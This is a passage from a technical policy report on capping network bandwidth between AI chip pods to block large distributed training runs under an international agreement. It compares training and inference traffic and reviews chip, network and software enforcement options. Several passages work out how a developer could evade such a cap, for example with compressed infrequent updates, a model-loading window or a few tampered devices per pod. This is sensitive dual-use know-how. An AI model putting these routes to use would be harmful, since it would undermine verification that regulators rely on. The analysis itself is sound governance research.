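That imbalance grows with the number of groups, and the formula does not capture it. For Llama on 128 pods, the same settings would require each pod to upload at about 480 Mb/s and, if it fetched the updates of all 127 others, to download at about 61 Gb/s. A central server could add up the updates first, but different pods pick different entries to send. If they picked independently, the sum of 128 updates would have values in 87% of its entries, so the download from the server would lose most of the compression. The server could compress the sum again, though Covenant-72B did not test this.

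### What Covenant-72B's scores show

Lidin and colleagues compare their model, Covenant-72B, with two models trained in ordinary clusters. K2 has 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, from 2023, was trained on 2 trillion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, K2 65.5% and LLaMA-2-70B 65.6%. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a text, Covenant-72B scored 80.6%, K2 82.9% and LLaMA-2-70B 84.3%.

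These are good results for a run that used somewhat less computation than either of the others. It isn't possible to tell from them how much the method lowers quality, because the models were also trained on different data. Covenant-72B scored 62.5% on MMLU, lower than both other models, until a short final phase of training on better data raised its score to 67.1%. A clean comparison would need a second model of the same size, trained on the same data in one cluster, and nobody has published one.

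Earlier models trained over the internet did much worse. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% on MMLU, compared with 41.7% for the smaller LLaMA-2-7B, though LLaMA-2-7B had twice as much training data. Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model trained by groups that sent compressed updates at every step, scored 24.2%, about what random guessing would achieve on four-option questions. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) argues that the poor performance of the early 10-billion-parameter models is weak evidence about the method's potential, since their developers mainly wanted to prove that such runs were possible. Covenant-72B's results suggest that the method did have more potential than those models showed.

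The next table applies each run's settings to the Llama example, starting from 6.2-second steps and 16-bit entries. It shows how much data a pod would have to send if the settings worked equally well for Llama, which no one has tested.

| Run | Largest model | Groups | H | c | Upload per Llama pod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 2023 | 0.4 billion | 8 | 500 | 1 | 2.1 Gb/s |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 14 | 100 | 2 | 5.2 Gb/s |
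| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 12 billion | 8 | 24 | 1 | 44 Gb/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit updates, 2026 | 2 billion | 8 | 24 | 4 | 11 Gb/s |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72.7 billion | 20 | 30 | 73 | 0.5 Gb/s |

The values of H have fallen since 2023. Lidin and colleagues say that INTELLECT-1's longer interval of 100 steps hurt performance, and recent progress has come from compression and better merging. A training run that combined the largest H in the table with the largest c might not produce a good model. Still, a data transfer cap that looks tight enough to stop ordinary training may be hundreds or thousands of times too loose to stop these methods.

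### When the model does not fit in one pod

Every group in DiLoCo has to hold a full copy of the model and the optimiser's data. In a common set-up this takes around 16 bytes per parameter, or 6.5 TB for Llama. A pod of 128 H100s has about 10 TB of chip memory, which is enough for Llama but not for a model with a trillion parameters, unless the developer moves some of the data to slower memory or uses an optimiser that stores less.

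For larger models, a developer can split each copy across several pods with pipeline parallelism. The pods then have to exchange activations for every batch, so the developer can't reduce data transfer by making exchanges less frequent, only by compressing the data.

In the earlier arrangement of 16 Llama copies, each spread over eight pods, a middle pod exchanges 101 GB of gradients and 69 GB of activations per step. Covenant-72B's settings would cut the gradient upload to under 50 MB per step but would not reduce the activations. Sending the activations as 8-bit numbers would halve them to about 35 GB, which still requires 45 Gb/s. A developer who splits the model therefore loses most of the savings from low-communication training.

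Researchers have nevertheless run pipelines on slow or unreliable hardware, and Dong and colleagues list several:

- SWARM (2023) trained a model of about a billion parameters on 400 older T4 chips, rented cheaply on terms that let the provider take them back at any time. Several machines serve each stage of the pipeline, and faster machines receive more of the work. It also compresses the activations.
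- Varuna (2022) ran a 200-billion-parameter model on 300 chips of the same interruptible kind, and changes the number of pipeline stages as chips come and go.
- AQ-SGD (2022) sends compressed changes in the activations instead of the activations themselves. The largest language model in its tests had 1.5 billion parameters.

These projects show that pipelines can work over slow links and keep running when machines drop out. None of them reduces communication nearly as much as DiLoCo, and Kryś and colleagues list as an open question whether tensor or pipeline parallelism can achieve a similar reduction.

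A more radical approach is to train the parts of a model separately, so that no activations pass between them during training. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) train each block of layers on its own to recover the correct text from a version with random noise added. The blocks work together only when the finished model runs. On a small test of predicting text one byte at a time, their error was 1.36, against about 1.32 for a model trained in the usual way. The work comes from a company that promotes the method, and the test is far too small to show whether it would work for a large language model. If it did, a developer could train a model too large for any one pod without sending activations between pods.

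### Whether the methods will keep scaling

Covenant-72B is still small by the standards of leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B. It also estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020.

Epoch AI wrote in its December 2025 forecast that training over the internet could grow until it reaches the limits of the internet itself. It found a thousandfold gap in computation between such training runs and those of leading developers, and the gap is about the same for Covenant-72B. The computation used rose about eightfold from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B over about 15 months, or roughly fivefold per year. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but at that rate the gap would not close. Growth of 20-fold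 per year would close it in about five years if leading developers continued to grow at their present rate.

Kryś and colleagues also expect large companies to stay ahead, because they can adopt any improvement volunteers develop. They estimate that start-ups in this field had raised about $145 million by 2025, and cite a goal of matching OpenAI's o3 reasoning model by the end of that year. Covenant-72B's scores are closer to those of models from 2023.

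However, this gap is not strong evidence that a bandwidth cap would work. Kryś and colleagues distinguish "decentralised" training by volunteers from "distributed" training, in which one organisation controls chips at several places. An owner evading a cap would be doing distributed training. Covenant-72B's organisers used updates from at most 20 groups per round, or about 160 chips, although an average of 24 groups submitted them. They also had to deal with strangers who might cheat or leave. An owner of thousands of chips in capped pods has far more hardware and does not face that problem.

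Such an owner needs a method that works with many groups. Developers have some reason for optimism, because the loss in quality appears to shrink as models and datasets grow. Douillard, Rush and colleagues conclude that the method performs best relative to ordinary training in large runs, where it is also most useful. Lidin and colleagues attribute their model's lower scores to differences in data and training recipe, and suggest that methods like theirs can extend to the largest runs.

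But neither Google's experiments nor Covenant-72B went beyond 20 groups, and Google's team got worse results with 16. More groups would probably cause more trouble, because the net changes from different groups have little in common and because each added group enlarges the total batch. Each group in Covenant-72B processed about 390,000 tokens per step. With 110 such groups, the total would be 43 million tokens per step, which approaches the largest batch DeepSeek used for V3. The developer could give each group a smaller batch, but the chips would then work less efficiently.

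Not everyone has reproduced the good results, even at small scale. Acker and colleagues (2025) tried a version of DiLoCo on a small open-source language model and found it worse than data parallelism. Douillard, Rush and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each team made the method work during pretraining. If they are right, a developer can't count on the good results without a lot of tuning.

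The number of groups needed depends on the size of the pods and of the prohibited run. Lucid Computing's 72-chip rack would need about 110 years to perform 10^27 FLOP. Twenty racks working together with no loss of efficiency would need five and a half years, and finishing within a year would take about 110 racks. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, 20 racks would need less than seven months. Existing experiments have already used that many groups, though with smaller models. To finish the larger run within a year, a developer would need more than five times as many groups as Covenant-72B used.

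## Where a cap could sit between training and inference traffic

A cap has to leave a pod enough bandwidth to serve users at full speed, but too little to train with other pods. The range of caps that do both has narrowed. Low-communication methods have greatly reduced the bandwidth needed for joint training. With Covenant-72B's settings, a pod training Llama 3.1 405B would upload about 60 MB/s instead of 131 GB/s. Inference has also become much faster, so a pod now needs more bandwidth to serve users than it did in 2024.

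### How much text a pod sends and receives

For text, a pod needs bandwidth equal to its tokens per second times the bytes per token. Scher and Thiergart allow 17 bits per token, enough to number every entry in Llama's 128,000-token vocabulary. Meta reported that 16 chips could process about 5,000 prompt tokens per second. At that rate, a 128-chip pod would process 40,000 tokens per second, which requires 85 KB/s of incoming bandwidth. Generating answers is slower, at about 1,000 tokens per second on 16 chips, so the pod would send out only 17 KB/s. Scher and Thiergart plan for the larger figure, which assumes the pod only processes prompts.

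As a cross-check, the same pod takes in 45 KB/s of text while it trains. Inference needs only a third as much computation per token, so if the pod used its chips equally well for inference, it could read up to about 135 KB/s.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume 72 chips, each handling 10,000 tokens per second at two bytes per token, which comes to 1.44 MB/s. That is 17 times the 2024 estimate with little more than half as many chips, so the traffic per chip is 30 times higher.

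Most of the difference comes from the model. Their estimate is for DeepSeek-R1, which uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input tokens per second for a server with eight H100s. That is about 6,500 per chip, or 21 times the Llama figure on the same type of chip. Using fewer parameters per token accounts for a factor of about 11, and better software and lower-precision arithmetic probably account for the rest. The same 128-chip pod in Scher and Thiergart's example would need 1.7 MB/s if it served DeepSeek at this speed.

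Newer chips add to this traffic. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 7,583 output tokens per second per chip on Nvidia's 72-chip rack, 2.7 times the H100's rate. But a newer model on a weaker chip can need far less bandwidth. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports 8,450 input tokens per second per server of H20s, a slower Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. At eight chips per server, 72 H20s would take in only about 150 KB/s.

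The assumed 10,000 tokens per second is a reasonable figure for a busy rack, though not the maximum. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* reports measurements from May 2026 of up to 14,659 tokens per second per chip, or 2.1 MB/s for the rack, but each user then receives only about 18 tokens per second. When each user receives 125 tokens per second, each chip produces 4,130 tokens per second and the rack needs 0.6 MB/s.

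These totals count prompts and answers together. The May test used equal amounts of both, so the 2.1 MB/s is about 1.06 MB/s in each direction. A newer rack reached 12,534 tokens per second per chip in a later SemiAnalysis comparison, where prompts were eight times as long as answers. That would be about 1.6 MB/s in and 0.2 MB/s out.

Even a large inference service can transfer very little data. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's online service took in 608 billion tokens and produced 168 billion in 24 hours. At two bytes per token, the service received an average of 14 MB/s and sent 3.9 MB/s. One Llama pod training with Covenant-72B's settings would upload four times as much data per second as DeepSeek received from all its users.

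Operators could also send less data for the same text. Scher and Thiergart expect that compression could bring text below one bit per token, which would reduce the 1.44 MB/s to under 90 KB/s. That seems optimistic for varied text, since even large language models can't predict it well enough to compress it that much. It would be easier to avoid resending repeated text. In DeepSeek's service, 56% of the input tokens matched text that the system had already processed and stored, such as the earlier part of a conversation. A user's software could send only the new part, provided the request went back to the pod that held the rest. This requirement conflicts with Lucid Computing's idea of sending each request to a random pod.

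### Images, split inference and research

A 1 MB image is as large as 500,000 tokens of text, so a pod capped at 1 MB/s could send only one such image per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that image generation stayed under 1 MB/s in their tests, but they used four chips and requested one image every two seconds. A 72-chip pod could produce images much faster. Video strains the link less than one might expect, because a short clip takes so much computation that a pod sends files less often.

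Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting most pods to text and running image and video work in pods with extra oversight. Operators could also compress images before the capped link and restore them on the other side, though Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult. They think banning image generation in capped pods would be a significant sacrifice, but perhaps an acceptable one if the stakes are high enough.

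A cap would also stop operators from splitting one request between pods. Inference has two phases, which suit different hardware. The model processes the prompt during prefill and generates the answer during decoding. During prefill it stores intermediate results for every token, called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the prompt for each new token. If one pod does the prefill and another the decoding, the first has to send the KV cache to the second.

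*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measures this traffic. For prompts of 32,000 tokens, a server with eight H200 chips produces between 2.6 and 60 Gb/s of KV cache, depending on the model. Newer "hybrid" designs are at the lower end because most of their layers store a fixed amount of data, however long the prompt is. Even in Moonshot's trillion-parameter hybrid model, the cache for a 32,000-token prompt is 735 MB, about 11,000 times as large as the prompt.

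The same work describes a planned system in which 32 H200s handle the prefill of long prompts and 64 H20s in another cluster do the rest. The link between them would carry 13 Gb/s on average, which is about 1,600 times a cap of 1 MB/s and more than 25 times what a Llama pod would upload with Covenant-72B's training settings. A limit on volume alone therefore could not allow this kind of inference while still blocking that kind of training.

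Operators would lose some output by keeping prefill and decoding in one pod, but not a great deal. Moonshot calculates, from measured speeds and a model of the whole system, that splitting the work increases output by about 15% for the same money. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others already separate prefill from decoding. They could still do so inside a pod that has enough chips for both. The pod would also have to contain the disks that store old KV caches.

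Research is harder to accommodate. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that experiments use a significant share of AI chips, but they did not test such work. An experiment that fits in one pod can run at full speed once its data is there. However, a pod of 128 H100s training a model with a billion parameters would process about 17 MB/s of text, so the operator would have to store the text inside the pod first. At 1.44 MB/s, a trillion tokens would take 16 days to arrive.

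Scientific simulations, such as weather models, would slow down more if they needed several pods. Each group of chips simulates one region and has to exchange border data with its neighbours at every time step. If a border held 40 MB of data, one exchange would take 40 seconds at 1 MB/s. Such work needs uncapped chips that are supervised in some other way.

### Scher and Thiergart's cap, step by step

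Scher and Thiergart's proposal of 1 Mb/s comes from five steps:

1. Ordinary training needs 131 GB/s per pod in each direction and inference needs 85 KB/s, a gap of about 1.5 million.
2. They assume that low-communication methods could reduce the training traffic 10,000-fold. Exchanging updates every 100 steps gives a factor of 100, and compressing each update gives another 100.
3. That leaves 13.1 MB/s, or 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, as the training traffic to block. It is still 154 times what inference needs.
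4. They set the cap at 125 KB/s, which is 1 Mb/s, in each direction. Inference then has about 47% more bandwidth than it needs.
5. A training run that needs 13.1 MB/s would be about 105 times slower under this cap.

The weakest evidence in 2024 was for the second step. The original DiLoCo experiments matched ordinary training with 500 steps between exchanges, but on a model with only 150 million parameters. With 1.1 billion parameters, OpenDiLoCo did slightly worse than ordinary training at 125 steps and worse still at 500. The compression estimate came from CocktailSGD, a 2023 method that shrank gradients 117-fold without harming the result, but this was shown in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Scher and Thiergart multiplied the two factors to get their estimate and say that this is imprecise.

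The slowdown in the last step assumes that the developer keeps exchanging updates every 100 steps and waits for each transfer to finish. The developer could instead let the pods continue training during the transfer. One compressed update would take 18 hours to send, in which time each pod would complete more than 10,000 steps. The chips would stay busy, but the copies of the model would drift much further apart than in any published experiment, so the cap would make the model worse instead of making the run longer.

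Scher and Thiergart's check against pipeline parallelism finds a 2,000-fold drop in speed, but this overstates the cap's effect. Their hypothetical model is 128 times as deep as Llama, so if it is equally wide, each token takes 128 times as much computation. Even with unlimited bandwidth, the pods could process only about 21,000 tokens per second. With 100-fold compression of the activations, the cap allows 1,250 tokens per second. The cap itself would therefore slow training by a factor of 17, or 34 with backward-pass traffic included.

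The conclusion probably still holds at 1 Mb/s, because nobody has shown 100-fold compression of activations in a large training run. Without compression, the slowdown would be about 3,400-fold. The example also requires a model with about 16,000 layers joined by unusually narrow connections, and no one has trained anything like it. But the safety margin depends on how far developers can compress activations, and Scher and Thiergart warn that sparser model designs could make compression easier.

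### The same calculation with 2026 figures

The newer inference estimate of 1.44 MB/s is more than 11 times the 2024 cap, so a 72-chip rack serving DeepSeek under that cap would be idle more than 90% of the time. If most tokens travel in the same direction, the estimate also exceeds the hard limit of 1 MB/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose. They based that limit on their test runs and on what they call rough visual cues in the graphs, and they would like a method for calculating limits instead.

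Covenant-72B provides better evidence about training traffic than Scher and Thiergart had, because it combined infrequent exchanges with compression in one large pretraining run. This reduced its traffic about 2,200-fold, less than a quarter of the assumed 10,000-fold reduction. With the smaller reduction, a cap would have to block training traffic of 60 MB/s instead of 13.1 MB/s.

By these figures, training needs about 42 times as much bandwidth as inference. The comparison mixes two kinds of pod, 128 H100s for training and 72 newer chips for inference, but that makes little difference. A pod that performs F FLOP per second can process F / (2 × A) tokens per second in inference, where A is the number of active parameters. At two bytes per token, its inference traffic is F / A bytes per second. Low-communication training of a model that uses all its parameters needs F / (3 × T × H × c), where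 T is the number of tokens each pod processes per step, H the number of steps between exchanges and c the compression factor. If the chips work equally well at both tasks, the speed F cancels out of the ratio:

training traffic / inference traffic = A / (3 × T × H × c).

For DeepSeek's 37 billion active parameters and 131,072 tokens per step, this gives 43. Faster chips and bigger pods raise both kinds of traffic by the same factor, so on their own they don't narrow the gap.

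Larger batches narrow the gap between training and inference traffic. Covenant-72B's groups each processed three times as many tokens per step as a Llama pod. With that batch size, training traffic falls to 20 MB/s and the ratio of training to inference traffic falls to 14. Serving smaller models also narrows the gap, because the chips process text faster. For a model with 3 billion active parameters, the ratio would be between 1 and 4, although a pod serving such a model might hit other limits before reaching that speed.

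The next table shows how much several caps would slow a Llama run on 128 pods, assuming transfers overlap fully with computation. The slowdown cannot exceed a factor of 128, the number of pods.

| Cap per pod, each way | Share of the 1.44 MB/s for inference | Slowdown with Covenant-72B's H and compression | With its larger batch as well | With the 10,000-fold allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) | 9% | 128 | 128 | 105 |
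| 1 MB/s | 69% | 60 | 20 | 13 |
| 1.44 MB/s | 100% | 42 | 14 | 9 |
| 2.1 MB/s | 146% | 28 | 10 | 6 |
| 125 MB/s (1 Gb/s) | 8,700% | none | none | none |

A cap of 2.1 MB/s gives inference about the same spare capacity as Scher and Thiergart allowed, but it can't slow training 100-fold, as they wanted. A three-month run would take seven years with Covenant-72B's H and compression, which should deter most developers. It would take about two and a half years with the larger batch, and a year and a half with the 10,000-fold allowance. A government determined to break an agreement might well wait that long.

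To train at full speed under this cap, a developer using Covenant-72B's compression would have to extend the interval between exchanges from 30 steps to about 850, or about 290 with the larger batch. An interval of 290 steps is within the range that DiLoCo reached on small models, but DiLoCo did not use compression. We don't yet know whether a large model could tolerate both compression and such a long interval, and the answer matters more for the cap than the exact inference estimate.

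Pipeline parallelism also becomes a greater threat at 2.1 MB/s. In Scher and Thiergart's example, the run would slow by a factor of about 200 with uncompressed activations, but only by a factor of two with their 100-fold compression.

The last row shows Lucid Computing's proposed limit, which wouldn't slow the Llama run at all, even on 128 pods. The company claims a 350-fold slowdown, but for a far larger model that probably wouldn't fit in one rack during training.

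### Choosing the size of a pod

The cap limits joint training across pods, but how much a pod can train alone depends on its size. At 40% of its theoretical speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so a pod of 128 would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 229 days. Using Llama's actual training speed instead gives 225 days. The same pod could match the computation used to train Covenant-72B in under four months, without sending any data to another pod.

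Newer chips make this problem much worse when the ceiling on training compute is low. At the speed Lucid Computing assumes for its 72-chip rack, a 10^24 FLOP training run takes only 40 days. A treaty that banned runs above 10^24 FLOP could not rely on bandwidth caps between such racks, because each rack could exceed the limit by itself. For a 10^24 FLOP run to take at least a year, a pod could hold no more than about 80 H100s or eight of the newer chips. These pod limits rise in proportion to the ceiling, so a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would allow pods of 800 newer chips.

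Scher and Thiergart chose pods of 128 chips because Llama's developers used 128 for each copy of the model in most of its pretraining, and because larger groups make inference more efficient. A model needs far fewer chips just to run. In 2024, about ten were enough to hold some of the best models, though eight H100s could not quite hold Llama in 16-bit form. Scher and Thiergart also point out that if each pod had only four chips, a data centre could show that it was not running very large models efficiently.

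Small pods cost ordinary operators money. The SemiAnalysis measurements from May compare the 72-chip rack with B200 servers, in which only eight chips share the fastest links. At 125 tokens per second for each user, the rack produced 4.4 times as many tokens per chip, at 15 cents per million tokens compared with 58 cents for the servers. At 25 tokens per second, the difference in output per chip was only 15%, and at the fastest speeds the B200 servers did better.

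The loss from a real eight-chip pod could be larger than this. The B200 servers in the test could still exchange data at 400 Gb/s per chip, and prefill and decoding ran on separate servers. Under a cap, each pod would have to do everything with its own eight chips.

The cap also has to scale with pod size. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate is equivalent to 20 KB/s per chip, so an eight-chip pod needs only 160 KB/s. If a regulator gave every pod 1.44 MB/s regardless of size, an operator could divide a rack into nine small pods and get nine times the bandwidth. The groups in Covenant-72B had at least eight chips each and uploaded about 1.56 MB/s on average, so that allowance would hardly have slowed their uploads. A per-chip cap avoids this problem. At 20 KB/s per chip, the original 125 KB/s limit would support fast inference only on pods of six chips or fewer.

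### Loading a model through the cap

Loading Llama would take 75 days under a cap of 125 KB/s, nine days at 1 MB/s, and four and a half days at 2.1 MB/s. Even four and a half days is too slow for an operator who wants to introduce a new model or replace a broken pod, so operators will need a separate way to load models under any cap tight enough to slow training.

Storing model parameters on disks inside the pod removes most of the need to send them over the capped link. The operator can load them from disk to restart the chips after a failure or to switch between stored models, and only has to send parameters over the link when adding a new model.

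For that, a combination of Scher and Thiergart's physical switch and Sarbakysh and Moskvin's trusted server could work as follows:

1. The operator copies the new parameters to a server that the verifier trusts.
2. The server records their size and checks that the agreement permits the transfer.
3. The switch opens a fast link into the pod, just long enough for that amount of data.
4. The switch closes again. Outgoing traffic stays under the normal cap throughout.

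Without the check in the second step, the link would help a developer train. Suppose the switch opened every 48 hours under the 1 Mb/s cap. A pod could train alone for about 28,000 steps, upload its changes in about 25 hours using Covenant-72B's compression, and then load a merged model through the switch at full speed. The result might be poor, since this interval between merges is more than 50 times the longest in the published experiments, but there's no reason to allow it.

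The server could compare cryptographic fingerprints of the model parameters loaded into pods. These are short codes that change if any parameter changes, and they would not reveal the parameters to the verifier. An operator who serves users loads the same few models into many pods and replaces them occasionally, so new parameters every two days would look suspicious. But companies that host many customised models would have to explain much more frequent changes.

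### Separate limits for upload and download

A single limit for both directions doesn't use the full gap between training and inference traffic, because inference traffic is usually heavier in one direction, while joint training needs both. Scher and Thiergart suggest setting a separate limit for each direction, based on the work each pod claims to do.

A rack that mostly reads long documents might receive 1.6 MB/s and send 0.2 MB/s. With about 50% to spare, its operator would need a limit of 2.4 MB/s for downloads but only 0.3 MB/s for uploads. A training run with Covenant-72B's H and compression needs to upload at 60 MB/s, so its uploads would take 200 times as long under that limit. A developer with 128 pods would do better to train on just one. Even with the 10,000-fold allowance, the slowdown would be 44-fold, compared with sixfold under a cap of 2.1 MB/s in both directions.

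A pod that generates long answers needs the opposite arrangement, with a tight limit on downloads. Covenant-72B's method would work poorly under that limit because each group downloads the updates of all the others. That could change if a central server could recompress the sum of the updates without degrading it.

The gain is smallest for pods that receive and send about the same number of tokens. Operators would also have to sort requests by type, and a pod could not switch freely from summarising documents to writing long answers. But a strict upload limit with a looser download limit would let models accept pictures and video as long as they replied in text.

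### Changing the cap over time

Scher and Thiergart expect the right limits to keep changing, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin's later estimate of inference traffic per chip is already 30 times as high as theirs. A fixed limit in an agreement would soon make new chips and models too slow to use. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose that the verifier start with a default of 1 to 10 Mb/s and that operators negotiate a higher limit if they can show that their inference needs it. Their own inference estimate of 1.44 MB/s (11.5 Mb/s) is above that default range, so a busy rack could need an exception from the start.

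Those negotiations should consider training as well as inference. An operator can nearly always show that a faster chip or a smaller model needs more bandwidth, but the same increase may also be enough for a better training method. Each review would therefore need two new measurements: the traffic of the busiest permitted inference, and the least traffic with which anyone has trained a large model well. If the training figure is no longer many times the inference figure, raising the cap defeats its purpose, and the operator has to accept slower inference, smaller pods or closer inspection.

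Scher and Thiergart think it unlikely that better training methods will completely close the gap between training and inference traffic, but recent progress makes this less certain. INTELLECT-1 cut traffic about 200-fold compared with ordinary training, and Covenant-72B, some 15 months later, cut it about 2,200-fold. Another 11-fold improvement would reduce the present 42-fold gap to about fourfold.

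## Enforcing a cap in chips, cables and data centres

A cap must be adjustable if regulators have to revise it every year or two, but if it has to hold against a government, that government must not be able to change it alone. The four main ways of imposing a cap balance these needs differently. Manufacturers can build the limit into the chips or into a secure processor beside each chip, and operators can install it in the network equipment or run it as software.

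### Fixed sets and other limits inside the chip

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how hardware could let the chips in a fixed set, or pod, link at high speed only with one another. The design relies on a root of trust, a protected circuit whose keys and instructions the owner can't easily change. The chips check for changes to their firmware (low-level software) and for extra chips in the pod, and stop working if they find either.

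RAND's 2024 paper proposed the fixed set as a way to exempt chips from export rules. According to its abstract, which Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* reproduces, the paper analyses who might attack such mechanisms, how, and what protection would help. Kulp, the RAND paper's first author, is also a joint lead author of the 2025 work. That work lists as open questions how large a pod should be, how much outside bandwidth it should have, how to check its integrity remotely, and how to replace a broken chip securely.

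Operators would regularly have to replace broken chips. If each chip fails about once a year, as Google assumed in its simulation of large training runs, a pod of 128 has a failure roughly every three days. A restart may fix many of these, but some will need new hardware. The pod then has to accept a chip from outside the original set, and an owner could try to use the same procedure to enlarge the pod.

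A limit set permanently at the factory would also leave more and more of the pod's capacity idle as inference gets faster.

O'Gara and colleagues describe an alternative with an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip may communicate with. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. Only a trusted body such as a regulator can authorise a change to the cap. The chips look up the current cap periodically and cut connections if it has fallen.

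The chips could also encrypt everything they send, so that only chips with the right key can use it. Whoever issues the keys then decides how many chips can work together. The H100 already has hardware to encrypt traffic between it and the server's main processor. Its NVLink ports, which carry the fast traffic between chips, would probably need the same hardware. Companies also have a reason to want encrypted links, because they protect models from theft.

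Both designs have a weakness that matters especially for joint training, because a developer can combine pods without breaking every chip. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could pass the averaged gradients between pods. If one device per pod is enough, tampering with a 128-chip pod costs less than a hundredth as much as tampering with all its chips. Chips can also send data through the server's main processor instead of their fast links, which is slower but would be fast enough for low-communication training.

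The verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering. This is awkward for an agreement between the United States and China, because the leading chip designers and factories are mostly in the United States and allied countries. China would have to believe that its rivals had added only the limit to the chips. The United States would need similar confidence in chips designed in China.

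Limits built into new chips also would not affect existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million leading AI chips already in existence. A fixed set would take years to cover most of the world's computing power, even if every factory adopted it tomorrow. Once installed, it would be the hardest of the four kinds of limit to remove, provided the seller has actually fixed it. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes a similar risk for export controls, where manufacturers could sell chips with "configurable" link speeds that buyers could change later.

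### A secure processor beside the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would put the rules in a separate secure processor instead of fixing them in the AI chip. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed adding such mechanisms to AI chips to support international agreements. According to Scher and Thiergart, the processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. An enclosure around the processor and the AI chip could destroy the chip if someone tried to open it.

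The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) proposes setting the rules by multilateral decision and delivering them to the device as cryptographically certified firmware. Governments could therefore raise a cap together when inference needs more bandwidth, but none could do so alone. The memo also requires that bypassing the checks be technically infeasible, even through very sophisticated physical tampering.

Besides counting bytes, a secure processor could in principle recognise an approved model and let it into a pod at full speed while still blocking a merged training update. This would solve the loading problem without a separate trusted server. But a processor that can read the chip's memory could also check directly whether the chip is training, and a cap would then mainly be a backup for that check.

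Simpler forms of this protection already exist. According to CNAS (2024), a US think tank, Apple uses hardware mechanisms to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone, and Google uses them to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. A treaty needs much stronger protection, because the opponent may be a state that owns thousands of the devices and can take some of them apart in a laboratory.

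Both sides also have to trust the secure processor itself. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite a 2026 survey of ways to check a chip's design and manufacture. It concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Someone could hide a malicious circuit in the design or replace part of the finished chip package, and no software update could fix either.

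Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) targets deployment in 2027. That seems possible for a demonstration but very optimistic for hardware that two rival governments would both trust, since each would want years to look for flaws.

### Network equipment with a visible switch

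Scher and Thiergart propose changing the equipment that connects the chips, without changing the chips themselves. A physical switch would put a pod in slow mode for normal operation or fast mode for loading models. Anyone standing in front of the switch could see which mode the pod is in, and a camera could record it.

This requires much less trust in electronics. Inspectors can compare the cables with a plan, open the equipment and test it. They also need to track the equipment's supply chain, so that nobody delivers a "slow" cable or switch that secretly runs faster. The operator has to let foreign inspectors into the building.

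That access is a smaller extra demand if an agreement already provides for on-site inspectors and tamper-proof cameras, since both could also be used to check compliance with the cap. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and five include tamper-proof cameras.

Scher and Thiergart rate this approach as highly feasible and expect it to take less than two years. They say unplugging cables would work, though it may not be a good long-term solution. They are less certain about keeping all of a pod's traffic on the limited link and ruling out hidden devices, but they expect both problems to be solvable.

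In the switch design, the fast network stays in place, so the operator can restore full speed in minutes. Cameras and inspectors can detect this but not prevent it.

### Limiters run by the operator

The quickest option is for the operator to limit traffic using software or the network cards in its own servers. Cluster management programs already show operators how their chips are connected. O'Gara and colleagues call such software the easiest solution for a "friendly actor", but doubt that a regulator could rely on it without making tampering easy.

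Monitoring from inside the cluster is also incomplete. A server can detect its own connections, while network cards and switches can detect only the devices directly attached to them. Management tools may cover more of the network, but data centres use different layouts and suppliers, so one program may not work everywhere.

An operator could start using a software limiter almost immediately, but could also remove it with a single command. The verifier therefore has to trust the operator, which defeats the purpose of an agreement between rivals. Software limiters are still useful for finding out whether customers can tolerate a cap, and the 2026 prototypes served a similar purpose. Such limiters might also suit a domestic rule, where a regulator can question staff and punish false reports.

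A programmable network card with its own processor can enforce the cap without relying on the operator's software, if the verifier controls the card's keys and the operator can't rewrite its firmware. But the operator still physically holds it, so the card needs seals and inspections like any other network equipment.

### What a verifier has to establish

The verifier has to account for every link out of the pod, whichever equipment enforces the limit. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) describes separate networks for communication between chips, for stored data, and for users and administrators. In some data centres, two of these networks share switches. Physically separate networks are easier to inspect, because a cable's position is better evidence of where data can go than the address labels on the data.

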